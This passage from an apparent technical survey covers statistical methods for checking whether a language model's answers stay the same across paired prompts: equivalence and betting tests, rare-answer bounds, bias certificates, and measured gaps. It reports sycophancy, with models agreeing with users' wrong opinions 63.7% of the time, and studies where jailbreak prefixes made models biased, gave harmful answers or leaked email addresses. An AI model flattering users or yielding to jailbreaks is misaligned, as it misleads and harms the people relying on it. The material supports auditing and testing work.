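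The margin should depend on how much harm a difference would cause, as with the tolerance in an invariance bound, but authors often derive it from other measurements. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart, and repeats the test with 3 and 7 points as a check. A 5-point difference is small compared with those gaps, but that doesn't show it is harmless. The tester has to choose any margin before seeing the answers, because afterwards they could pick one wide enough for any model to pass.

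### Equivalence tests for whole texts

TOST needs a rate or an average score. Liu and Gandy extend the idea to entire distributions, using MMD as the distance. The null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least θ. If the tester can reject it, they conclude that the distributions are close.

They give two ways to decide whether the observed MMD is small enough. The first treats the estimate of MMD² as normally distributed and requires it to be at least 1.645 standard errors below θ². This is the more powerful method, but the estimate isn't close to normal when the true MMD is near zero. If θ is small, the test can therefore declare equivalence much more often than the intended 5% when the distributions are exactly θ apart.

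The second method avoids this with the triangle inequality. The true MMD between the two distributions is at most the observed MMD plus the distance from each sample to the distribution it came from. The tester estimates how large these two errors can be by *bootstrapping*, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing ones. The model passes if the observed MMD plus the 95th percentile of the combined error is still below θ. Because this adds the worst cases together, the test is conservative and passes fewer models that are truly close. Liu and Gandy tested both methods on normal distributions and images of handwritten digits, but not on language models, and the second controlled the error rate where the first failed.

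They also suggest choosing θ from the data, as the smallest margin at which two identical distributions would pass with a chosen probability, such as 80%. This guarantees reasonable power, but a tester with fewer answers gets a larger θ, so the same model can pass with a small sample and fail with a large one. That brings back the problem equivalence tests are meant to solve, unless the tester also checks that the resulting θ is acceptable.

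For language models, a more serious problem is that a small MMD doesn't guarantee a small TV. The earlier pair of distributions, each over half a million answers with none in common, has an MMD of 0.002 under the kernel that counts identical texts. With enough sampled answers, the pair would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01, even though its TV is 1. A kernel's blind spots are also more harmful in an equivalence test than in a significance test. In the earlier example of "yes, certain" and "yes, unsure", a significance test would miss the difference, while an equivalence test with the same kernel would lead the tester to conclude that the two distributions are close. A tester who needs a guarantee about particular answers should therefore label those answers and bound their rates directly.

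### Testing while the answers come in

Companies that run a model for months want to check it continuously, but an ordinary test is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, because every additional look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common practice in which a team compares an AI judge's scores with human scores over recent data and repeats a test at the 5% level after every new observation. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

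*Anytime-valid* tests remain correct however often the tester checks the results. Most of them work like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets can't gain money on average, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

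For the Great Wall prompts, take the null hypothesis that the user's opinion raises the rate of "agree" by at most 0.05. The tester draws one answer to each prompt and multiplies the wealth by

(1 + 0.5 × (A′ − A))/1.025,

where A is 1 if the answer to x is "agree" and 0 otherwise, and A′ is the same for x′. If only the answer to x′ is "agree", the wealth grows by 46%. If only the answer to x is, it falls by 51%, and otherwise it falls by 2%. A rise of 0.05 in the rate makes the average of the top line 1.025, so dividing by 1.025 ensures that the wealth can't grow on average under the null hypothesis. With the true rates of 0.10 and 0.30, it typically grows by 3.7% per pair and reaches 20 after about 80 pairs.

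*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible version to compare an updated model with the original. A scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the next ones, and dividing by e^ε builds in a tolerance ε. This tolerance applies to the largest difference that such a network can produce between its average outputs for the two sets of scores. Because the outputs lie between −½ and ½, this difference is never larger than the TV between the score distributions. For paired prompts, a tester could score one model's answers to x and x′, and an alarm would then be evidence that the TV exceeds ε.

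Richter and colleagues first removed the safety training from three models and tested for any change at all. The test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They then set the tolerance ε to 0.0038, the distance they had measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks all exceeded this tolerance, and the test detected all five every time within 4,000 samples. With larger tolerances, it raised fewer alarms. For translation quality, they instead set the tolerance to the distance between plain prompts and prompts with worked examples.

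Adding a tolerance doesn't make this an equivalence test, because the null hypothesis is still that the two models are close. A long period without an alarm may mean that they are close, or that the bets are poor at detecting a larger difference. This null hypothesis suits monitoring a model already in use, since the test limits false alarms. To limit the risk of approving a model that violates the specification, the null hypothesis has to be that the model violates it.

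Long-running checks also depend on the judge staying the same. Li keeps a fixed set of answers with human scores and regularly has the current judge rescore them. Because the answers are fixed, any drift in the judge's scores must come from the judge. A separate series of bets on these answers detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs. Human scores are expensive, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) reduces the number needed. Its betting test predicts the score for every prompt and corrects the predictions using human scores for a chosen sample. The test's margin δ serves as a tolerance.

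Betting can also show closeness if the tester bets in the other direction. The null hypothesis is then that the opinion raises the rate of "agree" by at least 0.05, and after each pair the tester multiplies the wealth by

1 + 0.27 × (0.05 − (A′ − A)).

The wealth can't grow on average if the rise is 0.05 or more. If the rate of "agree" is 0.10 after both prompts, the wealth typically grows by 0.7% per pair and reaches 20 after about 440 pairs. A second series of bets tests for a fall of at least 0.05 in the same way. The tester can check after every pair and pass the model once both series have reached 20. A model whose rate changes by 0.05 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

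## Can a check cover rare answers and untested prompts?

A model that passes an equivalence test on the two Great Wall prompts with a TV tolerance of 0.01 may still insult 1% of the users who state an opinion and none of the others. That is 10,000 insults in a million replies to users who state an opinion. The test also covered only one question, so it doesn't show how the model treats opinions about vaccines or tax law. Testers can narrow both gaps, but detecting rare answers requires very large samples, and testing randomly selected prompts can't rule out a failure on an unusual prompt that someone picks on purpose.

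### Limits on an answer nobody has seen

If an answer has probability p, then n independent replies all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. A sample of 300 replies without an insult shows that the rate is at most 1%, and it takes 3 million to show that it is at most one in a million.

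If the answer turns up in x of n replies, testers can use the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. Its upper end is the value of p at which x or fewer such replies would have probability α/2, and its lower end is the value at which x or more would have that probability. For two insults in 1,000 replies and α = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, so the upper end is about 30 times the lower. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so its confidence is at least 1 − α even for tiny counts. With no insults, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is about 3.7/n. This is above the 3/n given by the rule of three because the interval reserves half of the allowed error for the lower end.

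Models that look safe do give harmful answers on rare occasions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests, but this judge probably errs less often than that, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo.

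### What a limit on ratios costs

A ratio limit caps how many times as likely any answer can be after one prompt as after the other, so it would forbid an insult that only opinionated users receive. To check the limit, the tester has to see the insult often enough to compare its rates after the two prompts. Suppose the limit is 2 and the insult has the same probability p after both prompts. If the tester draws equally many replies to each, about half of the insults will come from x′, compared with two thirds if the insult were twice as likely after x′. Showing that the share is below two thirds, with a 5% error rate and a 90% chance of success, takes about 72 insults, or 36 per prompt. The tester therefore needs about 36/p replies per prompt, which is 360,000 if p is one in 10,000 and 36 million if p is one in a million.

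That calculation covers one known answer. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that no number of samples is enough if the limit applies to every possible answer. Suppose the permitted ratio is 2 and two models both give some answer a probability of one in 2 million after x. After x′, one model gives it a probability of one in a million, which complies, while the other gives it one in a trillion, so the ratio is 500,000. A tester who draws 1,000 answers will almost certainly never see this answer from either model, and the same is true of any larger sample if the answer is rare enough.

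A finite number of samples is enough to test the limit if it also allows a small excess probability δ, as approximate differential privacy does. With k possible answers, Gilbert and McMillan's test takes on the order of k/α² samples, where α is the error that the tester accepts in δ. Any test needs at least nearly k samples, and at least about 1/α². Privacy researchers often want δ to be around 10⁻⁸, and an α of that size would require about 10¹⁶ samples. The 1/α² requirement comes from cases where the excess is part of the probability of a common answer, one that appears about half the time. Testing a specific rare answer takes closer to 1/α samples.

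They also proved that verifying a privacy guarantee is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test can verify the limit with r answers per prompt, and a model clearly violates the limit on prompts x and x′. Someone who knows the model and has r answers to one of these prompts, but doesn't know which, can generate r answers to x and run the test on the two sets. If the test passes, the unknown prompt was probably x. So if a limit is so strict that no one could notice a violation from r answers, no test can verify it with r answers per prompt either.

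Privacy auditors usually look for violations instead. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as returning a lower limit on the privacy parameter, which can refute a claimed guarantee but not confirm it. When a tester can name the dangerous answers in advance, a cap on their rate after each prompt is more practical than a ratio limit. A sample of 30,000 replies with no insults puts the rate of insults below one in 10,000, whatever the ratio is.

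### Searching for rare answers

Testers who run the model themselves don't have to wait for rare answers. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, in which they shift the model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its original probability divided by its altered probability, so an answer that became 2,000 times as likely counts as 1/2,000 each time it occurs.

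This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and could estimate rates around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy, on 20 leading questions and two models. For paired prompts, the same altered answers could give both estimates, weighted by their probability after x for one and after x′ for the other. But a low estimate doesn't set an upper limit on the true rate. If the alteration doesn't make some kind of harmful answer more common, the sample will probably contain none of that kind, and the estimate will be too low.

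Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 with the rewording that raised it most. If answers are labelled only "harmful" or "harmless", the TV between these two prompts is 0.0015, which is well within any usual tolerance, even though a harmful answer is about 300 million times as likely with the rewording.

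Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree of possible answers instead. Their method needs a checker that can label an unfinished text harmful, with the rule that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues. The search goes as follows:

1. Average the model's activations over 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, and take the difference as a "harmful direction".
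2. Score each unfinished text by how closely its activations point in that direction, multiplied by its probability.
3. Extend the text with the highest score by its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens.
4. When a text becomes harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.

As with the truncated trees in the section on model checking, missing branches can only make the total too low. A poor harmful direction makes the search slower, not wrong. Nazeri and colleagues compared this with ordinary sampling on four requests, with 1,000 generated tokens for each method:

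| Request | Model | 95% interval from sampling | Lower limit from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0 to 0.25–0.28 | 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 0.04–0.05 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 0.09 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Robbing a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 0.09–0.12 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

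The ranges cover five temperatures and two values of k. Sampling found no harmful answers, but an upper limit of 0.26 corresponds to only 12 complete answers, so it had little chance of finding one. For the first three requests, the checker was a list of three words or phrases, so an answer that merely mentioned one of them counted as harmful. The tree proves such answers are possible but gives no upper limit on their rate. For the bank robbery request, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in a million to one in ten.

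Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, get both a lower and an upper limit by counting all unfinished texts towards the upper limit. Their program always extends the most likely unfinished text. They prove that no other order can resolve every text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. With the same budget, their version of the method by Nazeri and colleagues proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did, and it proved none safe.

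The limits are still far too wide for rare answers. On a toxicity test with replies of at most 32 tokens, the average lower and upper limits on the probability of a non-toxic reply from Qwen3-4B were 0.684 and 0.908. After about two minutes per prompt, the program had left 22% of the probability unresolved. To prove that a rate is below one in a million, it would have to leave no more than a millionth unresolved.

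*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) predicts a lower limit on how many replies a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears.

### What limits on two prompts say about the pair

All these methods work on one prompt at a time. Suppose they show that p, the probability of an insult after x, lies between L and U, and that p′, the probability after x′, lies between L′ and U′. Then p′ − p lies between L′ − U and U′ − L, and p′/p lies between L′/U and U′/L.

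Lower limits alone therefore can't prove that the model meets or violates a ratio limit. If the tree search gives lower limits of 10⁻¹⁰ after x and 10⁻⁶ after x′, both true rates could still be 10⁻⁵. To prove that the model violates a ratio limit of 2, the tester also needs an upper limit below 5 × 10⁻⁷ after x, which takes 6 million clean replies. To prove that it complies, the tester needs a positive lower limit after each prompt, and the upper limit after each prompt must be at most twice the lower limit after the other. Two upper limits are enough to bound the difference between the rates, because if both rates are below 0.0001, they can't differ by more than 0.0001.

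### From tested pairs to most pairs

A requirement that holds "for every pair" can be checked pair by pair only if the pairs are listed, and a specification that covers any factual question and any opinion has too many to list. Testing a random sample supports the weaker claim that most pairs drawn from a stated distribution comply. By the same rule of three, if 300 random pairs all comply, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the distribution violates the bound.

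The verdict on each pair also depends on sampled answers, so it can be wrong, but this only slightly weakens the limit on the share of violating pairs. If a share f of all pairs violates the bound and the test wrongly passes a violating pair at most 5% of the time, a random pair fails with probability at least 0.95f. The 300 passes then limit f to 1.05% instead of 1%.

Gilbert and McMillan study the same relaxation for privacy. They conclude that efficient verification without inside information must tolerate violations on both unlikely outputs and unlikely inputs. The tester must also know the distribution of inputs quite accurately. If the distribution of pairs from real users is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the tested one, the share of violating pairs could rise from 1% to 6%.

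Software engineers call a stated distribution of uses an *operational profile*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherloua, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a particular operational profile.

### Certifying counterfactual bias

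*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2025) is the closest published example for paired prompts. It defines a *counterfactual prompt set* as prompts that are identical except for a word that identifies a demographic group and shouldn't affect the answer. It uses 250 pairs about men and women in various professions, and 48 about stereotypes of black and white people.

For each pair, they drew 50 random prefixes and put each one in front of both prompts. The model then gave one sampled answer to each prompt, and a detector decided whether the two answers together showed bias. From the 50 verdicts they computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result. The prefixes came from three distributions:

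- *Random tokens.* Each prefix was 100 tokens of nonsense.
- *Mixed jailbreaks.* Each prefix was a known jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training, with instructions from another jailbreak inserted and about 1% of the tokens replaced.
- *Noisy jailbreaks.* These added small random changes to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model, which requires access to the weights.

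They tested nine models. These are the results for six of them on the profession prompts, with the intervals averaged over all 250 pairs:

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Noisy jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.30–0.52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.60–0.83 | – |
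| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.44–0.67 | – |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.80–0.96 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | – |

Without a prefix, Mistral looked at least as fair as any other model, but with mixed jailbreaks more than half of its results were biased. The good scores are less informative, because even the best possible score, 50 unbiased results out of 50, gives an interval of 0.93–1.0. The lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), which still allows bias in up to 7% of cases.

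Each certificate covers one pair of prompts with one distribution of prefixes, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe it as a statement about average behaviour, not the worst case. With 250 certificates at 95% confidence, up to 12 or 13 intervals may miss the true value. The detector for the profession prompts agreed with human judges in 76% of cases and found only half of the answers the judges considered biased, so the true probabilities of unbiased results are probably lower than estimated.

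The certificates also don't bound a distance between answer distributions. On the stereotype prompts, the detector reports bias if the model agrees with the stereotype about one group but not the other. It therefore flags a model that agrees half the time for both groups in half of all trials, even though the label distributions are identical. It never flags a model that always agrees with the stereotype. Comparing single answers caused the same problem in the first section. To certify an invariance bound, the tester would have to draw many answers to each prompt, test the distance for each pair of prompts, and count the pairs that fail.

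Wadhwa and colleagues separate the two sources of randomness in this way, but for single prompts. Their program checks each of 300 random prompts without sampling, so the Clopper-Pearson interval covers only the choice of prompts. They tested whether five models would leak email addresses. For each model, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution had a more than 10% chance of making it reveal an address. The distribution combined 50 requests with various jailbreaks, so the result doesn't extend to other requests. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues extend certification to distributions of whole conversations.

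### The budget for 1,000 pairs

If the specification lists 1,000 pairs, the tester can test them all. Take the equivalence test from the previous section, with a margin of 0.05 on the rate of "agree" and true rates of 0.10. How many answers the tester needs depends on what the results are supposed to show:

| Claim | Chance that a violating pair passes | Chance that an unchanged pair fails | Answers per prompt | Total |
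|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate result for each pair | 5% | 10% | 780 | 1.6 million |
| All 1,000 pairs comply | 5% | 0.01% | 2,200 | 4.4 million |
| Every pair on a list of passes complies | 0.005% | 10% | 2,200 | 4.4 million |
| Both of the last two | 0.005% | 0.01% | 4,400 | 8.7 million |

The claim that all pairs comply needs no correction to the 5% error rate, as with several labels for one pair. But the model fails the check if even one pair fails by chance. For all 1,000 unchanged pairs to have a 90% chance of passing, each pair must have a 99.99% chance.

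A list of passing pairs, however, needs a correction, because each violating pair is another chance of an error. If all 1,000 pairs were exactly at the margin, about 50 would pass at the 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by 1,000, as in the section on sample sizes. A tester looking for violations needs the same correction, since 1,000 ordinary significance tests on unchanged pairs would raise about 50 false alarms. These corrections multiply the number of samples needed by three to six, while going from one pair to 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000.

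Checking for rare answers takes many more replies. Showing that the rate of insults is at most one in 10,000 after each of the 2,000 prompts takes 30,000 replies per prompt, or 60 million in all, and none may contain an insult. A model that insults users once in a million replies is a hundred times below that limit, but it would produce about 60 insults and fail.

### Why pooling the answers misleads

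Drawing only one or two answers for each pair and comparing the pooled totals can't establish invariance, because opposite shifts can cancel out, as in the two-question example in the section on distances. Pooling works for checking a cap on the average rate of insults, where 30,000 clean replies spread over all the prompts are enough.

This is likely to happen with users' opinions. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly when the user states no opinion, 90% when the user states a correct opinion, and 50% when the user states a wrong one. If half the opinions are correct, the pooled rate is 70% with or without opinions. The TV between the pooled distributions is then 0, although the TV for every pair is 0.20. The model would pass an equivalence test on the pooled answers, and collecting more answers would make this wrong conclusion look more certain. Pooling can understate the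 average TV but never overstate it, because the TV between two averages is never larger than the average TV.

Changing the label can help, but only when the tester can predict the direction of the shift. If the tester instead counts answers that match the user's opinion, and scores the answers to the plain question against the same opinion, the pooled rate rises from 50% to 70%.

Another method needs no prediction and only two answers to each prompt. Let A be 1 for a correct answer to x and 0 otherwise, and define A′ the same way for x′. The tester computes A′ − A using the first answer to each prompt, repeats this with the second answers, and multiplies the two differences. The differences are independent and each equals the true gap in accuracy on average, so their product equals the squared gap on average, which is positive for a shift in either direction. In the example, the average product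 is 0.04. With 1,000 pairs and 4,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.013, so the tester would usually detect the effect.

Showing closeness this way is harder. Even if the opinions had no effect, the 95% upper limit on the average squared gap would be about 0.02, so the average gap could still be almost 0.15.

### Why random pairs don't cover a chosen worst case

If a share f of the distribution violates the bound, a test of m random pairs misses all the violations with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. If one pair in a million violates it, a test of 1,000 random pairs misses every violation 99.9% of the time. That may be acceptable if users' prompts are random draws from the same distribution, but it does not protect against someone who looks for a violating prompt and then uses it every time or posts it online.

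A check can effectively miss a prompt even when its distribution includes every prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that their random prefixes give some probability to every possible jailbreak of the same length, including undiscovered ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, however, any particular 100-token prefix has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, so a jailbreak that worked every time would have no visible effect on the certificate.

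Statistical forecasts of the worst case have the same limit. If a share F of requests has a probability of harm no greater than τ, the chance that at least one of n random requests exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.999 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both parts, and the result is weak evidence about new kinds of request. The formula also holds only if nobody chooses the requests on purpose.

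A deliberate search for bad prompts can find a violation, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A guarantee for every prompt has to come from the way the system works. *Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues) offers one for a different requirement, that a model built for a narrow task stay on topic, and its bound also applies to adversarial prompts. For invariance, a developer could add a filter that deletes the user's opinion from the prompt before it reaches the model. Whenever the filter turns x′ into exactly x, the two answer distributions are equal, including for rare answers. But an opinion the filter doesn't recognise still reaches the model.

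## How far apart are answer distributions in models measured so far?

Measured gaps between the answer distributions of paired prompts range from almost nothing to about half of all answers. Even the same prompt can produce quite different distributions when two different programs serve the same model. Most studies report how often answers change rather than the total variation distance (TV), but their figures are often enough to calculate a range for it. Most of the models measured are small and have downloadable weights.

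### The same prompt on two serving programs

Price and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM and SGLang. They sampled 512 stories about a robot learning to paint from each, all 500 tokens long, at temperature 1 and with k = 20. The likelihood-ratio estimator gave the TV of 0.586 mentioned in the section on distances, with a sampling error of at most about ±0.03.

About half of this distance comes from truncation. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities, so the token ranked 20th sometimes differs between them. If a story contains even one token that the other program excludes, that program could not have generated it. Such tokens appeared in 29% of the stories, although a rate of about one in 1,500 tokens is enough to affect that many.

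The rest comes from tokens that both programs allow but with slightly different probabilities, typically about 5% apart. If these differences were independent, they would add up to √500 × 0.051 = 1.14 in a story's log probability, or a factor of about three. That alone would give a TV of about 0.43, close to the average of 0.42 for the stories that both programs could write.

The distance depends heavily on k:

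| Tokens allowed at each step | TV | Part from excluded tokens | Part from differing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The last column rises mainly because more stories fall into it. Those stories contribute between 0.4 and 0.5 each on average, whatever the value of k.

The TV also varied with the prompt, ranging across six prompts from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. Code is more predictable, with an average token probability of 0.70 compared with 0.54 for the story, and the two programs differ less on high-probability tokens. The typical difference is about 4.5% at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.1% at 0.99. Price and colleagues compared only these two prompts in such detail and call this explanation for code's lower TV suggestive.

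The other two estimates in the section on distances, 0.363 and 0.423, used batches of 256 and 1,024 instead of 512. They are lower than 0.586 partly because of batch size and partly because the recalculation used the 100 most likely tokens instead of 20, which removed much of the effect of truncation. The difference between 0.363 and 0.423 is a better measure of the effect of batch size.

These results show that a tight bound on whole texts is not achievable if the two prompts may run on different programs. To bring the TV over 500 tokens down to 0.05, the typical difference per token would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%, and almost no story could contain an excluded token. Running both prompts on one program under fixed conditions gives a much better baseline. When the batches stayed the same, repeated calculations of a token's probability agreed to within about 0.03%.

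All these figures are for exact texts. The distance between the distributions of a label, such as whether the story has a happy ending, could be close to zero.

### Rewording the prompt

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury separated the effect of wording from sampling noise. They asked eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories. Each reply had to be in JSON and contain the category, a short quotation from the article and three key phrases. They used four wordings of the instructions, and each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0.2.

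Rewording the prompt had little effect on the categories most models chose. Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category in all three runs of the original prompt for 97.7% of articles, and it chose the same category under the original and reworded prompts for 94% to 95%, so rewording added two to four percentage points of disagreement. Rewording added no detectable disagreement for Falcon3-7B, which chose the same category for 94% to 96% of articles both between two runs of the original prompt and between the original and reworded prompts.

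The format was much less stable. These are the shares of replies that met every requirement, for three of the models:

| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% | 40.8% |

For Qwen, the first rewording lowered the share by 0.496, so the average TV between whole replies across the articles is at least about 0.5. Sampling noise can't explain this drop, since all three runs of the original prompt gave the same format result for 91% of articles.

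However, the wordings may not be fully equivalent. The original prompt and the second rewording specify that the key phrases must be a "list", but the first and third rewordings, the two on which Qwen fails, never use that word. In the example Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen's mistake is leaving out the brackets that mark a list. Llama-3-8B fails on a different pair of rewordings, so the missing word doesn't explain its results. A large gap can come from a flaw in the choice of paired prompts as well as from a flaw in the model.

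Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, made a similar comparison for right and wrong answers. They put about 400 questions to four models in seven wordings each and sampled five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. An automatic check tested whether the wordings meant the same, and human annotators agreed with it on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording.

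The difference between these two rates gives information about the TV. If a model is right with probability p under one wording and q under another, the rates differ by (p − q)², which follows from the formula for repeated answers in the section on sample sizes.

For Qwen, the average squared gap is therefore 0.172 − 0.066 = 0.106. The gap |p − q| is the TV between the two distributions over the labels "right" and "wrong". No gap exceeds 1, so the average gap is at least the average squared gap. It is also at most the square root of the average squared gap. The average TV is thus between 0.11 and 0.33, above the 0.078 between the two wordings of the R.A. Fisher question.

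Trying five different wordings, rather than one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance that all five answers were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 answers from each of 42 models to each of five wordings of 30 open-ended queries. Similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings, averaged 0.821 between two answers to the original wording and 0.781 between an answer to the original and an answer to a rewording. If answers to a rewording are as similar to each other as answers to the original are, the squared MMD is 0.821 + 0.821 − 2 × 0.781 = 0.08. This shows a real shift in content or style, but it can't be converted into a TV distance.

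Creative tasks need more answers per prompt because the outputs vary so much. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from the same model, and warns that researchers who sample one answer per prompt may mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt. In *AlienBench* (2026), where models invent alien creatures, the average novelty score of Mistral Large 4 was 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Each average comes from only ten answers, so some of this spread may be noise.

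### Changing a person's identity

A model's answer to a medical question may change when the patient's gender changes, even if gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 exam questions. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of a small DeepSeek-R1 model's answers. Rewording one sentence, which changed about as many tokens, altered 14.1% of them. For a larger model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

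Yang and colleagues conclude that the small model shows no special sensitivity to gender. An invariance bound asks a different question, which is whether the two answer distributions are close. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence after the gender swap was 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale the divergence is never larger than the TV, so the average TV would be at least 0.10, and at most 0.37 by the inequality in the section on distances. A model this far from invariance fails a tolerance of 0.05 whether or not a rewording has the same effect. (These are reasoning models, so if each measurement followed a single chain of thought, some of the distance is sampling noise.)

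A second experiment used 100 descriptions of patients, three yes-or-no questions about their care, and two Llama models. To measure sampling noise, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7. They tested four changes: swapping gender terms, removing them, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. Of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 showed a larger divergence than repeated sampling would produce. Only two of these 14 divergences also clearly exceeded the divergence from a matched rewording, and both came from adding colourful language on the smaller model.

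Variation among a model's repeated answers can affect whether a test detects an effect. When the patient's gender changed, both models' answers about whether the patient could manage at home diverged by about 0.02. The result was significant only for the larger model, whose repeated answers varied less than half as much as the smaller model's by the same measure.

Some identity effects can be distinguished from the effects of rewording. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by about 0.5. That would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but most of the models' probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. The bias was therefore consistent but barely changed the probabilities, and the average TV was small.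 Swapping gender changed the answer more often than rewording did, by less than one percentage point.

A model could also violate an invariance bound by a wide margin without any evidence that it responds to a change of race differently from other edits. In 70 scenarios about decisions such as approving a request, changing a person's stated race from white to black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by about 1.0 on average, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. Yet no change of gender, race or age had a significantly larger effect than a matched rewording.

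### Stating the user's opinion

The running example assumes that a user's opinion raises the rate of "agree" by 0.20, but real models can shift further. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

A model may give some of the same wrong answers without the user's opinion, so the agreement rate can be larger than the gap. The model's accuracy on the plain questions limits how often this happens. If it answers 70% of them correctly, it gives the user's wrong answer to at most 30%. An agreement rate of 63.7% would then mean a gap, and therefore an average TV, of at least 0.337.

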